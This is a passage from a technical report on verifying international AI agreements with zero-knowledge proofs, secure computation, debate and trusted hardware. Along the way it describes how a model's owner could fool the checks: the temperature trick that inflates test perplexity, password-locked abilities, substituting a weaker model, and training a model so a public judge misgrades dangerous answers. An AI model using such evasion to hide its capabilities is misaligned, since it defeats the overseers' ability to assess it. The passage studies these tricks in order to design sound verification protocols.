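A and B can avoid the problem by keeping the proof interactive, which also makes it harder for B to search for a lucky challenge. For a non-interactive proof, Song assumes that B may try $2^{64}$ times and requires 315 samples. If the random seed comes from outside and the error target is less strict, Song allows for $2^{30}$ attempts and requires 153 samples.

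Software errors have let people forge proofs even when the underlying mathematics was sound. In April 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had found an unusually efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic curves. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits exploited memory and logic errors in Google's code to publish a proof that it had an even better circuit, although it had not found one (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the errors, and its scientific result stands, but anyone relying on the proofs alone would have believed Trail of Bits' false claim too.

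Anthropic tried to reduce this risk by proving FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Constantin notes that Claude helped build the system and that its choices can be hard to audit, which was another reason to use Lean. The team wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof. The Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. But the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code are separate, and the team does not promise that they match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they mean what the two states think they mean.

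The prover has no machine-checked proof of correctness, but soundness doesn't require one, because a correct verifier will reject false claims whatever B's prover does. An error in the prover is mainly a risk to B, since it could leak weights or prevent B from proving a true claim. Each state can therefore write and inspect the program that protects it, without having to trust the other's software. They only need to agree on the exact statement to be proved and the format of the proof.

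### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming any algorithm, so nobody outside the group they informed can say exactly which proofs are at risk. They said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by the US standards institute NIST, which rely on different mathematics, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible.

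This advice suggests that the weaknesses are in the older methods that the new standards replace. Those methods are used to exchange keys and sign messages, and most rely on factoring large numbers or on discrete logarithms. One of the new standards is a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions, so the assurance covers the hash functions it uses. Proofs that rely on hashing are therefore probably unaffected, though this inference is weaker for FlashProve than for some other systems, because FlashProve uses BLAKE2b, a hash function that is not part of those standards.

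The announcement is one reason to be more suspicious of arguments that rely on elliptic curves, and a preprint is another. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites the preprint, *A Subexponential Time Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm*, dated 28 October, by Akshima, Bacho and colleagues. The best general attack known before then takes about $2^{128}$ steps on a typical 256-bit curve. A subexponential attack would be practical on larger curves than an exponential one, and might force provers to use much larger curves or stop using elliptic curves. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention the preprint, and nothing public connects it with what they found.

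B can use a broken assumption to forge a proof only if it knows of the weakness before A accepts the proof, but A can keep B's old commitments and proofs and attack their secrecy whenever a weakness is found, even years later. No commitment can be both binding and secret against unlimited computing power. If a root fits only one set of weights, a powerful enough A can find them by trying every possibility, and if it fits several, a powerful enough B can switch between them. B will prefer a scheme whose secrecy needs no assumption, because the weights may stay valuable for longer than the assumption lasts. A can accept such a scheme if it expects the binding to hold until it has checked the proof.

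The states could also require two proofs of each claim that rely on unrelated hash functions, so that B would have to break both to cheat. This would roughly double the computation. If one function began to look weak, B could commit to the weights again under a new one and prove in zero knowledge that both commitments are to the same weights. B would have to do this while A still trusted the old function, because afterwards A could not be sure which weights the old root had fixed.

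## When the test is a human judgment or an experiment

A program can score some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a test computer. Other tasks need a chemist to judge whether a synthesis would work, or a laboratory to make the compound and measure its toxicity. Nobody can write the chemist or the laboratory as a circuit, so B can't prove the chemist's judgment or the laboratory's result the way it proves M's answers. In the spot-check protocol, A's experts avoid this problem by reading 295 of M's answers and scoring them again. If those answers might contain a working weapon design, B will want a proof that doesn't show them to A.

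### Computations that consult an oracle

Theorists treat the chemist or the laboratory as an oracle, an outside source of answers that a computation consults but does not contain. An oracle-aided computation is an ordinary program that can send the oracle a question and receive the answer in a single step. If $D$ is the program, $f$ the oracle, $x$ the public statement and $w$ B's secret, then B claims that there is a $w$ for which

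$$D^f(x, w) = 1$$

For the 35% limit, $x$ contains the published root and the tasks, and $w$ contains the weights. The program $D$ runs M on the tasks, sends each answer to the experts for grading, and outputs 1 if M solved few enough.

Ordinary proof systems fail at the grading step. Suppose the numbers in the small sum-check example (0, 3, 2 and 6) are an expert's marks for four answers labelled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). At the end of the protocol, A needs the value of the polynomial at (10,7). No answer has that label, so the expert has nothing to mark. A could calculate the value from all four marks, but then it could simply add them up without the protocol. B could commit to a list of marks, but the commitment would not show that they came from the expert.

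*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem IP = PSPACE is false when computations can consult a black box, called an oracle. A proof system relativises if it works with any oracle, and most of the famous ones do not.

### Why some claims have no short proof

A better proof system could not solve the problem for every computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for an oracle that behaves like a random function.

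In an artificial example, an expert marks 1,000 answers as pass or fail, and B claims that the number of passes is even when it is odd. B picks one answer at random, pretends that its mark was the opposite, and otherwise follows the honest procedure. A sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true, unless it asks the expert about that answer. If A asks about $v$ answers, the chance that it includes that one is $v/1000$. To be wrong at most a third of the time, whether the claim is true or false, A has to ask for at least 334 marks.

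For some computations that ask the oracle $t$ questions, A must ask a number of questions proportional to $t$. More rounds of conversation do not reduce this number. Accepting an argument, which only has to be sound against a B with limited computing power, does not reduce it either, because B's trick takes hardly more computation than an honest proof. Barbara and colleagues also show that when a claim depends on a secret, B may have to send messages about as long as the secret, even if A can ask the oracle many more questions.

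The first result does not apply to the 35% limit because changing one of 14,000 marks moves the average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Why the verifier has to learn the secret

A might accept a long, slow proof if it kept B's secret hidden. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that such a proof is also impossible in general.

They illustrate the proof with drug discovery. A company claims to have a molecule that passes every test in a series, but its structure is a trade secret. In the small version below, three bits identify each molecule and there are three tests. A 0 means the molecule passed a test, and a 1 means it failed.

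| Molecule | Real results | Results B pretends to have |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

B claims that some row contains only zeros. No row in the real results does, so the claim is false. To cheat, B picks a row at random, here 101, and pretends that its results are all zeros. It then runs the honest prover's program on the altered table, with 101 as the secret.

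Now suppose the pretended table is the real one. B's claim is then true, and B honestly sends exactly the same messages. A can look up results for itself, but the two tables differ only in row 101. If A never looks at that row, it sees the same thing in both cases and must reach the same verdict. But a sound and complete protocol has to accept when B's claim is true and reject when it is false, so A must nearly always look at row 101 when B is honest. To do that, A has to submit molecule 101 for testing, which means it has learned B's secret.

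With eight rows, A could simply read the whole table. With 100 bits and 100 tests there are about $10^{30}$ rows, and A has almost no chance of finding a row of zeros by searching, so anything that leads A to the row must have come from B. Chiesa and colleagues prove a precise version. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that A rejects a true claim, $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a false one, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that it can recover a valid secret from the conversation. Then

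$$\alpha + \beta + \varepsilon \ge \left(1 - 2^{-m}\right)^{2^m} \approx 0.37$$

where $m$ is the number of bits and the right-hand side is the chance that a random table has no row of zeros. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are each 1%, $\varepsilon$ is at least about 35%. Only about 37% of random tables have exactly one row of zeros, and the proof shows that A recovers the secret in about 95% of those cases.

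The theorem holds even if A is allowed much more time than the computation takes, and even if B is willing to let A learn part of the secret. It doesn't contradict the theorem that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, because that theorem applies only when a program can check the evidence without outside help.

### How random is an expert?

Both proofs assume that the oracle behaves like a random function, so its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. The proofs show that no protocol works for every oracle, but a protocol might still work for a particular chemist or assay.

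Real experts' marks are far from random. Experts tend to give similar marks to similar answers, and anyone who has read a few hundred of an expert's marks can predict many of the rest. Similar molecules often have similar effects, although a small change sometimes makes a large difference. A protocol could use such structure if someone could describe it exactly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give an argument system in which the verifier queries the oracle only once, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. They call this a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that a chemist's judgment is close to such a polynomial.

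The result about short proofs is probably less worrying for a treaty, since few rules depend on every single mark. The result about secrecy looks closer to real cases. A laboratory can't test a compound without having it, and tests on similar compounds would give A only a rough idea of the secret compound's result, while also revealing roughly what the compound is.

### Debate between two provers

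One way around the limit on short proofs is to add a second prover who argues the opposite side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

In the example of the 1,000 marks, one prover says the number of passes is even and the other says it is odd. They can narrow the dispute by repeated halving, as in refereed learning, with the first prover stating whether each half has an even or odd number of passes. After ten rounds a single answer is left, and A asks the expert to mark it, so A needs one mark instead of at least 334.

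Brown-Cohen and colleagues define completeness and soundness for debate by requiring the honest side to win with high probability against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgments is enough to verify any computation the provers can carry out in reasonable time, however long it is. They extend this result to judges who sometimes give different answers to the same question. The verifier still has to follow the argument, and according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), this takes a number of queries at least proportional to $\log n$ if the result depends on all $n$ of its inputs.

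Debate requires one of the provers to be honest and able to win. Chen and colleagues object that two AI models may not be equally capable, and that perhaps neither has a reason to tell the truth. A dishonest prover can also build a long argument whose flaw is too hard for the honest one to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different form of debate to deal with this. If the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, a prover can learn it and steer the debate towards those mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to reduce this problem.

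A could solve the problem of honesty by supplying the opponent, but the opponent would have to read M's answers. Chiesa and colleagues prove that debate can't protect the secret in general. If both provers know the secret, a dishonest one can simply tell the verifier. If only one knows it, the other prover and the verifier can pool what they see and act as a single verifier, so the proof with the table applies.

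### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

A single prover is enough if a few wrong oracle answers cannot change the result. Chen and colleagues call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. B supplies all the answers and proves, with an ordinary proof system, that they lead to the claimed output. A then spot-checks the answers, as in the test of the 35% limit. About $1/\varepsilon$ checks are enough, because a false output requires more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers to be wrong.

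Their protocols also cover tests in which each question depends on earlier verdicts. For example, an expert might read M's plan, pick out the weakest step and ask M to improve it. In such tests, B must first commit to the earlier answers, so that it can't change them later, and then prove that it worked out each question correctly from them.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reduces the number of oracle calls such checks need by letting the verifier restore the prover to an earlier state. The restored prover has no record of the questions it already answered, so it can't adapt false answers to them. In an experiment with up to 67 million oracle calls, the verifier needed a median of about 76. The method uses no cryptography, but the prover must have nowhere else to store information, and the verifier must control the prover's machine, which B would not let A do.

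Many rules can be made robust, for example by taking the majority view of several experts on each answer, but an absence claim cannot, because one working design among a million answers makes it false. Robustness also doesn't keep the answers secret, since A still has to show the oracle each answer it checks.

### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues avoid both impossibility results by changing what the oracle returns. Whoever operates the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer:

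$$\hat f(q) = (a, \sigma), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(\mathrm{sk}, (q, a))$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer, and $\mathrm{sk}$ is the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without asking the oracle again.

B keeps the signed answers. It then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a secret $w$ and a list of questions, answers and signatures, that $D$ accepts when run on $w$ with those answers, and that every signature is valid. A program can check all of this, so an ordinary zero-knowledge argument works, and it can be short. The only cryptographic assumption is that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. In the molecule example, an honest B would hold the laboratory's signed zeros for row 101. A cheating B can claim that the row contains only zeros, but it can't produce the laboratory's signature on them.

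The signer sees every question, including any secrets in it. A must trust the signer to sign only genuine results and to protect the key. B must trust the signer not to pass on what it sees.

### Joint grading of a secret model

Suppose the agreement sets the 35% limit for tasks in weapons chemistry, and each state sends 20 experts to grade M's answers. The test could run as follows:

1. B commits to M's weights, and every expert publishes a public key.
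2. A public lottery chooses 2,950 tasks and the random numbers that M uses in its answers, so B can't pick the weakest of several replies.
3. B runs M in a closed building and shows each answer to one expert from each state. Each expert signs the task number, a hash of the answer and a grade.
4. B proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights produced every answer, that each answer has two valid signed grades, and that M's score is at most 32.5% according to each state's experts. The proof also reveals how many pairs of grades differ.

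At an hour per answer, the grading takes just under four weeks. The parties see and rely on different things:

| Party | What it sees | Whom or what it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| A's government | The root, the tasks, the public keys, the proof and the number of differing grades | Its own experts, the secrecy of their keys, and the cryptography |
| A's experts | The tasks and the answers they grade | The proof, to show that M wrote those answers |
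| B's government | Everything except the signing keys of A's experts | A's experts, to grade fairly and keep quiet about what they read |
| B's experts | The tasks and the answers they grade | The proof, to hide the answers from A's government |

A doesn't need to trust B's experts, because M must also pass when scored with the grades from A's experts. If A's experts unfairly marked failures as successes, more grades would differ between the two sides, and the agreement could void the test if the number of differing grades exceeded a set limit. Each state should also grade each task only once, since otherwise B could resubmit an answer until a tired expert failed it.

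A's experts work in B's building, and if B copied their signing keys, it could forge grades. A would therefore want the experts to sign on a device that A had built, but B would worry that the device was recording the answers. B could also forge grades if it could break the signature scheme, so the experts should not use one based on elliptic curves.

B takes the greater risk. An expert can memorise a short synthesis route, and searching people at the door won't prevent that. If the answers were divided among 20 experts, each would see only about 150, but a single good answer may be enough. Signed grades therefore suit tasks whose answers are sensitive but not disastrous to leak. For tasks whose answers would be disastrous to leak, the states could send the answers to experts or a laboratory in a third country, which both states would have to trust.

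The states could also replace the experts with an AI judge. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a model reads private inputs inside protected hardware, which signs a statement linking the inputs, the model and the verdict. *Attestable Audits* (2025) links a hidden model to its test result using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs code privately and signs a statement of what it ran. The states would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of each other's chemists. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar design for research grants. It recommends separate audits and human review of grading quality, because a signature shows only which model gave the grade.

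If the judge's weights are public, the judge is an ordinary program and B can prove its verdicts in the same way as M's answers, so the states need neither a signer nor a special chip. But B could also study the judge and train M to write working designs in a form that the judge marks as failures. A's experts would have to read some of the answers themselves to find out whether B had done this.

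## Testing a secret model with secret questions

A zero-knowledge proof hides B's weights but not A's questions, because B has to run M on the questions to produce the proof. B can then train the next version on them, so A needs new questions each time, and experts may take months to write a good set. Some questions also reveal A's secrets. A test about nerve agents shows which synthesis routes A knows, and a test about hacking may show which of A's own systems are vulnerable.

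Test questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models examined. To keep both secrets, A and B need a way to run M on the questions without either seeing the other's input.

### An imaginary third party

Suppose both states completely trusted a third party. B would give it the weights, and A would give it the questions. The third party would run M on the questions, score the answers, announce the result and forget everything else. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) replaces the third party with an exchange of messages between A and B.

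Cryptographers define its security by comparing the two situations. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing in the real exchange that it could not also achieve with the third party in place. As with zero knowledge, the proof describes a simulator. If A follows the rules, the simulator receives only A's questions $x_A$ and the result $f(x_A, x_B)$, where $x_B$ is B's weights, and it must write a transcript that A cannot tell from a real one:

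$$\mathrm{View}_A(x_A, x_B) \approx \mathrm{Sim}_A\big(x_A, f(x_A, x_B)\big)$$

*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) distinguishes curious attackers, who follow the protocol but try to learn secrets from the messages they receive, from cheating attackers, who may do anything. Most research on running models privately considers only curious attackers, but a state that would lie about its model would presumably cheat in the protocol too.

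### Computing on shared numbers

Many protocols start by splitting every secret into random shares. Take arithmetic modulo 97 again, and suppose B has a weight of 30 and A has an input of 45. B picks a random number, 71, sends it to A and keeps 56, because 71 + 56 = 127, which is 30 modulo 97. A picks 20, sends it to B and keeps 25. To add the two secrets, each side adds the shares it holds:

| | A's share | B's share | Total modulo 97 |
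|---|---|---|---|
| B's weight | 71 | 56 | 30 |
| A's input | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Weight plus input | 96 | 76 | 75 |

The share that A receives is equally likely to be any number, so it tells A nothing about the weight. The same is true of the share that B receives. Addition needs no messages at all, but multiplication does:

$$(71+56)(25+20) = 71\cdot 25 + 71\cdot 20 + 56\cdot 20 + 56\cdot 25$$

The last term is the problem, because only B knows 56 and only A knows 25. One solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose A and B already hold shares of 12, 8 and their product 96, and neither knows these three numbers. They reveal to each other the differences 30 − 12 = 18 and 45 − 8 = 37, which give nothing away because 12 and 8 were random. Then

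$$30 \cdot 45 = 18\cdot 37 + 18 \cdot 8 + 37 \cdot 12 + 96$$

On the right, every shared number either stands alone or is multiplied by a public number, so each party can compute its share of the product by itself. The prepared numbers can be used for only one multiplication.

A and B can batch the multiplications within a layer of M, but each layer has to wait for the one before. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) notes that matrix multiplication uses most of the resources when a model runs normally. Under MPC, most of the resources go to the non-linear steps between the multiplications, such as exponentials, which take many rounds of messages.

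### How many parties can be dishonest

Three theorems from the 1980s established that MPC is possible for any function a computer can calculate. They differ in how many dishonest parties they allow:

| Theorem | Curious parties | Cheating parties | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao, 1986 | One of two | None in the basic protocol | A hard computational problem |
| Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987 | All but one | Fewer than half, or all but one if the protocol may stop early | A hard computational problem |
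| Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988 | Fewer than half | Fewer than a third | Private channels between the parties |

The protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues remains secure even against unlimited computing power, but only if fewer than half of the parties are curious. With two parties that means none, so A and B can't use it alone. They would need at least three parties to guard against one curious state and four to guard against one cheating state. Otherwise they have to rely on a computational problem being hard to solve, and if someone later solved it, A could recover the weights from stored messages.

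Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson deal with cheating by having each party commit to its input and random numbers, then prove in zero knowledge that every message follows the rules. A party that breaks the rules can't produce the proof, but it can still stop participating.

Cleve's *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) showed that no protocol can fully solve this problem when half the parties may cheat. Suppose A and B want to toss a fair coin. B commits to a random bit, A announces a random bit, and B opens its commitment. The coin is heads if the bits match. B learns the result first and can refuse to open its commitment if it dislikes the result. If A then tosses a coin by itself, B gets the result it wants three times out of four. More rounds help, but *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, by Beimel, Omri and Orlov, restates Cleve's bound that with $r$ rounds,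 cheaters can still bias the coin by an amount at least proportional to $1/r$.

In general, then, two rivals can't guarantee that either both receive a result or neither does. If B sees first that M has failed, it can cut the connection and blame the network. Suppose a forbidden model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and A agrees to start again with new questions after every interruption. B then has about a 40% chance of getting a pass within ten attempts. A could receive the result first instead, but it could then suppress a pass, and an outsider couldn't tell which side had stopped. A third state would help if at least two of the three were honest. Cleve's theorem also gives A and B a reason to take their random numbers from a public lottery rather than toss coins between themselves.

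### Feeding in a different model

The imaginary third party would run whatever weights B handed over. B could therefore submit a weaker model than the one it uses, and the protocol would still meet the definition. In *Conan*, Chen, Li and colleagues point out that general protocols against cheating do not establish that the owner has used the model it claims.

The obvious repair is to make the joint computation check the weights against the published root. Hashing 140 gigabytes under MPC would take tens of trillions of joint operations, so Conan uses a cheaper kind of commitment. For each weight $w$, A holds two secret numbers, $k$ and $\Delta$, and B holds a tag:

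$$t = k + \Delta w$$

With $k=20$, $\Delta=10$ and $w=30$, the tag is 320, or 29 modulo 97. To use 31 as the weight, B would need the tag 39, but it doesn't know $\Delta$ and has only a 1 in 97 chance of guessing correctly. Real systems use a much larger prime. Tags add up the same way as the numbers they protect, so A can check B's work throughout the computation.

In Conan, the owner first proves in zero knowledge that the tagged model reaches a stated accuracy on data the client has chosen. The two sides then use MPC for the client's secret questions. Conan is up to 67 times faster than general protocols because it assumes that the client is curious but does not cheat. That assumption may suit a hospital that rents a model, but B could not make it about A.

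### A perplexity limit on secret text

A commitment shows that B tested the declared weights, but not that B uses them as it did in the test. Under the proposed limit on perplexity, for example, B gains if M appears to predict text badly. A keeps the test text secret so that B cannot train M to fail on that text alone, which would have little effect on M's other abilities.

However, B can raise the perplexity without knowing the text. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z$, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^z$. Suppose M gives the correct token a probability of 80% and one other token 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1. If B halves the weights of the last layer, every score halves and the odds fall to 2 to 1. The correct token now has a probability of 67%, and its loss rises from 0.22 to 0.41. The tokens keep the same order, so M's most likely token is unchanged.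 B can commit to these altered weights, pass the test, and then double the scores in daily use to restore the original probabilities. Most software for running language models can already do this with its temperature setting.

A could defeat this trick by measuring perplexity at many temperatures and taking the lowest value, but it would still miss an ability that M shows only after receiving a password.

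A can also cheat with its input. If A wants to accuse B of a breach, it can submit text that any model predicts easily, such as one sentence repeated a thousand times. B can't object because it can't see the text. To prevent this, a neutral party could supply the documents after B has committed. Alternatively, A could commit to a large collection, draw the test passages by lottery, and then show B some of the others.

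### What the results reveal

MPC hides everything except the result, but the result may reveal a lot. Suppose M's average loss is 2 on a text of 10,000 tokens, and A runs a second test with one token added. If the average rises to 2.0003, the extra token had a loss of about 5, so M gave it a probability of about 0.7%. By repeating this, A could collect M's predictions one at a time and train a copy on them. Conan treats such copying as out of scope for all protocols of this kind, because A learns only what follows from the results it is entitled to see.

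B can exploit results in the same way. It could submit a model that assigns near-zero probability to the name of one chemical. If the perplexity jumps, A's text contains that name. A commitment would limit B to one such attempt for each version of M.

The simplest protection is to reveal less. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit per test, while a score with six decimal places may reveal about 20. The agreement can also set a minimum length for the text and a maximum number of tests per year. These limits would leave A with less information for investigating a result that looked wrong.

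### What MPC costs in 2026

Das and colleagues audited 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on hidden data. Forty-nine hide both the input and the weights. Only four protect against cheating, 55 assume that every party may be curious but won't cheat, and the other three are unclear. The largest dense model that any of them has run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. As with zkSNARKs, the architecture usually stays visible.

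*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the few systems that protect against cheating. The table compares it with three others from the audit. Each system ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Weights | Measured time | Traffic | Parties and protection | Projected time for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 13 billion | 38 seconds per token, without preparation | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of prepared keys | Two and a key dealer, all curious at most | 115 seconds per token |
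| PUMA | 7 billion | 164 seconds per token | 2.1 GB | Three, curious | 27 minutes per token |
| BumbleBee | 7 billion | 832 seconds per token | 5.6 GB | Two, curious | 2.3 hours per token |
| Mosformer | 124 million | 313 seconds per 64-token text, including preparation | 36.7 GB | Three, one of which may cheat | None |

PUMA's figure leaves out the time it takes to read the question. *Puma* (Dong, Lu et al., 2025) gives the full time for one token as just under five minutes.

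Newer systems are faster, but their overhead is still high. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-large, a model with about 340 million weights, on 128 tokens in 3 seconds after preparation, compared with 4 seconds for SIGMA. It too assumes that the parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn each other's secrets. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SMASH*, report protection against cheating at up to 18.9 times the speed of earlier frameworks. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) name high overhead, especially for protection against cheating, as a reason few real applications use MPC.

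MPC would take too much time and storage to test the 35% limit. If M wrote 500 tokens for each of 2,950 tasks, a pair of machines running at SIGMA's projected speed would need more than five years. The keys would take up about 1.4 terabytes per token, or two million terabytes in all. Measuring perplexity is much more practical, because M only reads the text and can score every token in a passage at once. At 128 tokens per pass, a 100,000-token text would take about 25 hours, although the keys would still fill about 1,100 terabytes. A and B would both have to trust the dealer who made the keys. Each would also have to trust the other to follow the protocol, because SIGMA does not protect against cheating.

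Mosformer would need nearly six days and 57 terabytes of traffic to handle the same text with protection against one cheater among three parties, and that is for a model less than a five-hundredth the size of M. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues described protecting against cheating when there are only two parties as an open problem for such models.

MPC uses whole-number arithmetic and approximations, which also change the figure it measures. GPT-2's perplexity on a standard text was 37.5 in ordinary arithmetic and 37.6 under Mosformer. A faster setting gave 38.4. If the agreement's limit were close to M's true value, the states would have to specify the arithmetic as well as the text.

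### Trusting a chip instead

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, does the third party's job in hardware. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also hashes each layer of software as that layer loads, then signs the list of hashes.

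A and B compare this list with hashes they computed from the source code. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, each side sends its secret through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The software runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues, citing the chip maker NVIDIA, put the computing overhead of TEEs below 5%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which measured a model with 7 billion weights on several kinds of protected chip, calls TEEs the only pragmatic way to protect such computations currently. An enclave can also hash 140 gigabytes of weights in minutes and compare the result with B's published root, a check that would take far too much computation under MPC. But an enclave doesn't prevent the temperature trick or stop secrets from leaking through results. Whoever runs the machine can also switch it off, so an enclave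 doesn't guarantee fairness either.

This method is faster, but A and B have to trust the chip's maker. If the maker's certification keys or a chip's built-in secrets leak, someone can forge a signed statement about software that never ran. The lowest layers of software are closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild and check them. A business can reasonably assume that its cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against it, but two rival states can't make that assumption, especially if the chip maker is in one of them. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of building verification into chips and call for openly published, heavily vetted designs.

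Physical security is the other weakness. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report says that these chips typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks to extract their secrets. If the machine is in B's building, B's engineers can work on it for as long as they like, and if they succeed, they can read A's questions and forge the result. If A holds the machine, B's weights are at risk instead. The report recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it, and concludes that signed statements from chips in a data centre controlled by a hostile state are probably not enough on their own.

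### Pilots of confidential testing

The first trials used models and questions that needed little protection. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. *Attestable Audits* later ran standard safety tests on Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, and proposed recording the signed results in a public register.

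In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test in which both sides had something valuable to hide. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. The questions, which no model had ever processed before, came from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The model processed the questions inside an enclave on one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. Staff at AVERI, an auditing institute, decrypted and graded the answers. A second test used secret questions from Singapore's AI safety institute.

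B would object that AVERI could read the answers, and A would object to several other parts of this arrangement. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Outsiders could not fully rebuild that software to check its hashes. Some of Google's code for running the model also stayed hidden, and AVERI accepted this.

Hidden code could copy the questions out of the enclave. The design lets an owner hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Gemini's code relied on too many proprietary functions for this, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering work. B would have the same difficulty and a stronger reason to hide its code, because the code reveals M's architecture.

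M is also too large for the H100 used in the pilot, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, while M's weights alone take up 140. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to groups of protected chips, but according to the workshop report, current versions typically don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. For models that do fit, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now took more effort than computing. Two rival states would need more of both.

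## Proving how a model was trained

Some treaty rules concern how M was trained, such as a ban on training with weapons data or a limit of $C$ operations on a training run. A can't check these rules by testing M. A model that fails every question about nerve agents may never have been trained on text about them, or B may have trained it to fail. Reading the weights isn't enough either, because different training histories can produce the same weights.

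### Why the weights don't identify the data

Training repeats one small step many times. The computer takes a batch of examples, works out how the model's error on each would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. In its simplest form, the step is

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|Z_t|}\sum_{z \in Z_t} \nabla \ell(W_t, z)$$

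where $Z_t$ is the batch, $\ell(W_t, z)$ is the error on example $z$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The examples affect the new weights only through their average gradient.

Thudi and colleagues use this fact in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Unlearning means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model, for example after a patient withdraws consent. Their argument runs as follows:

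1. On one common definition, a model has unlearned a record if training without that record could have produced the same weights.
2. Two batches with no example in common can have average gradients so similar that the computer stores exactly the same new weights.
3. Replacing each batch in this way gives a second dataset, without the record, that leads to the same final weights.
4. A model trained on the record therefore already meets the definition, although its owner has removed nothing.

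A model with a single weight $w$ shows how the second premise can hold. It predicts $y$ as $wx$, and its gradient on an example is $(wx-y)x$. At $w=1$, the example $x=1$, $y=3$ gives a gradient of −2, and so does the example $x=2$, $y=3$. With $\eta = 0.1$, either one moves $w$ to 1.2, and nobody can tell from the 1.2 alone which example the owner used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an owner can't prove unlearning from the weights alone and has to prove what procedure it followed.

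Forging a substitute dataset for a real network is harder than one might expect from the argument. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier who recomputes the training steps can easily detect current forgeries, because their gradients don't match the originals closely enough. Infinitely many batches may share a gradient if examples can contain any real numbers, but it is harder to find one made only of permitted examples. This difficulty makes a detailed record of training more trustworthy, but it doesn't help a verifier who has only the final weights.

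The weights also don't show how much computation B used. B may have trained fifty models and kept the best. A therefore needs evidence that B commits to during the training run.

### Proving every update
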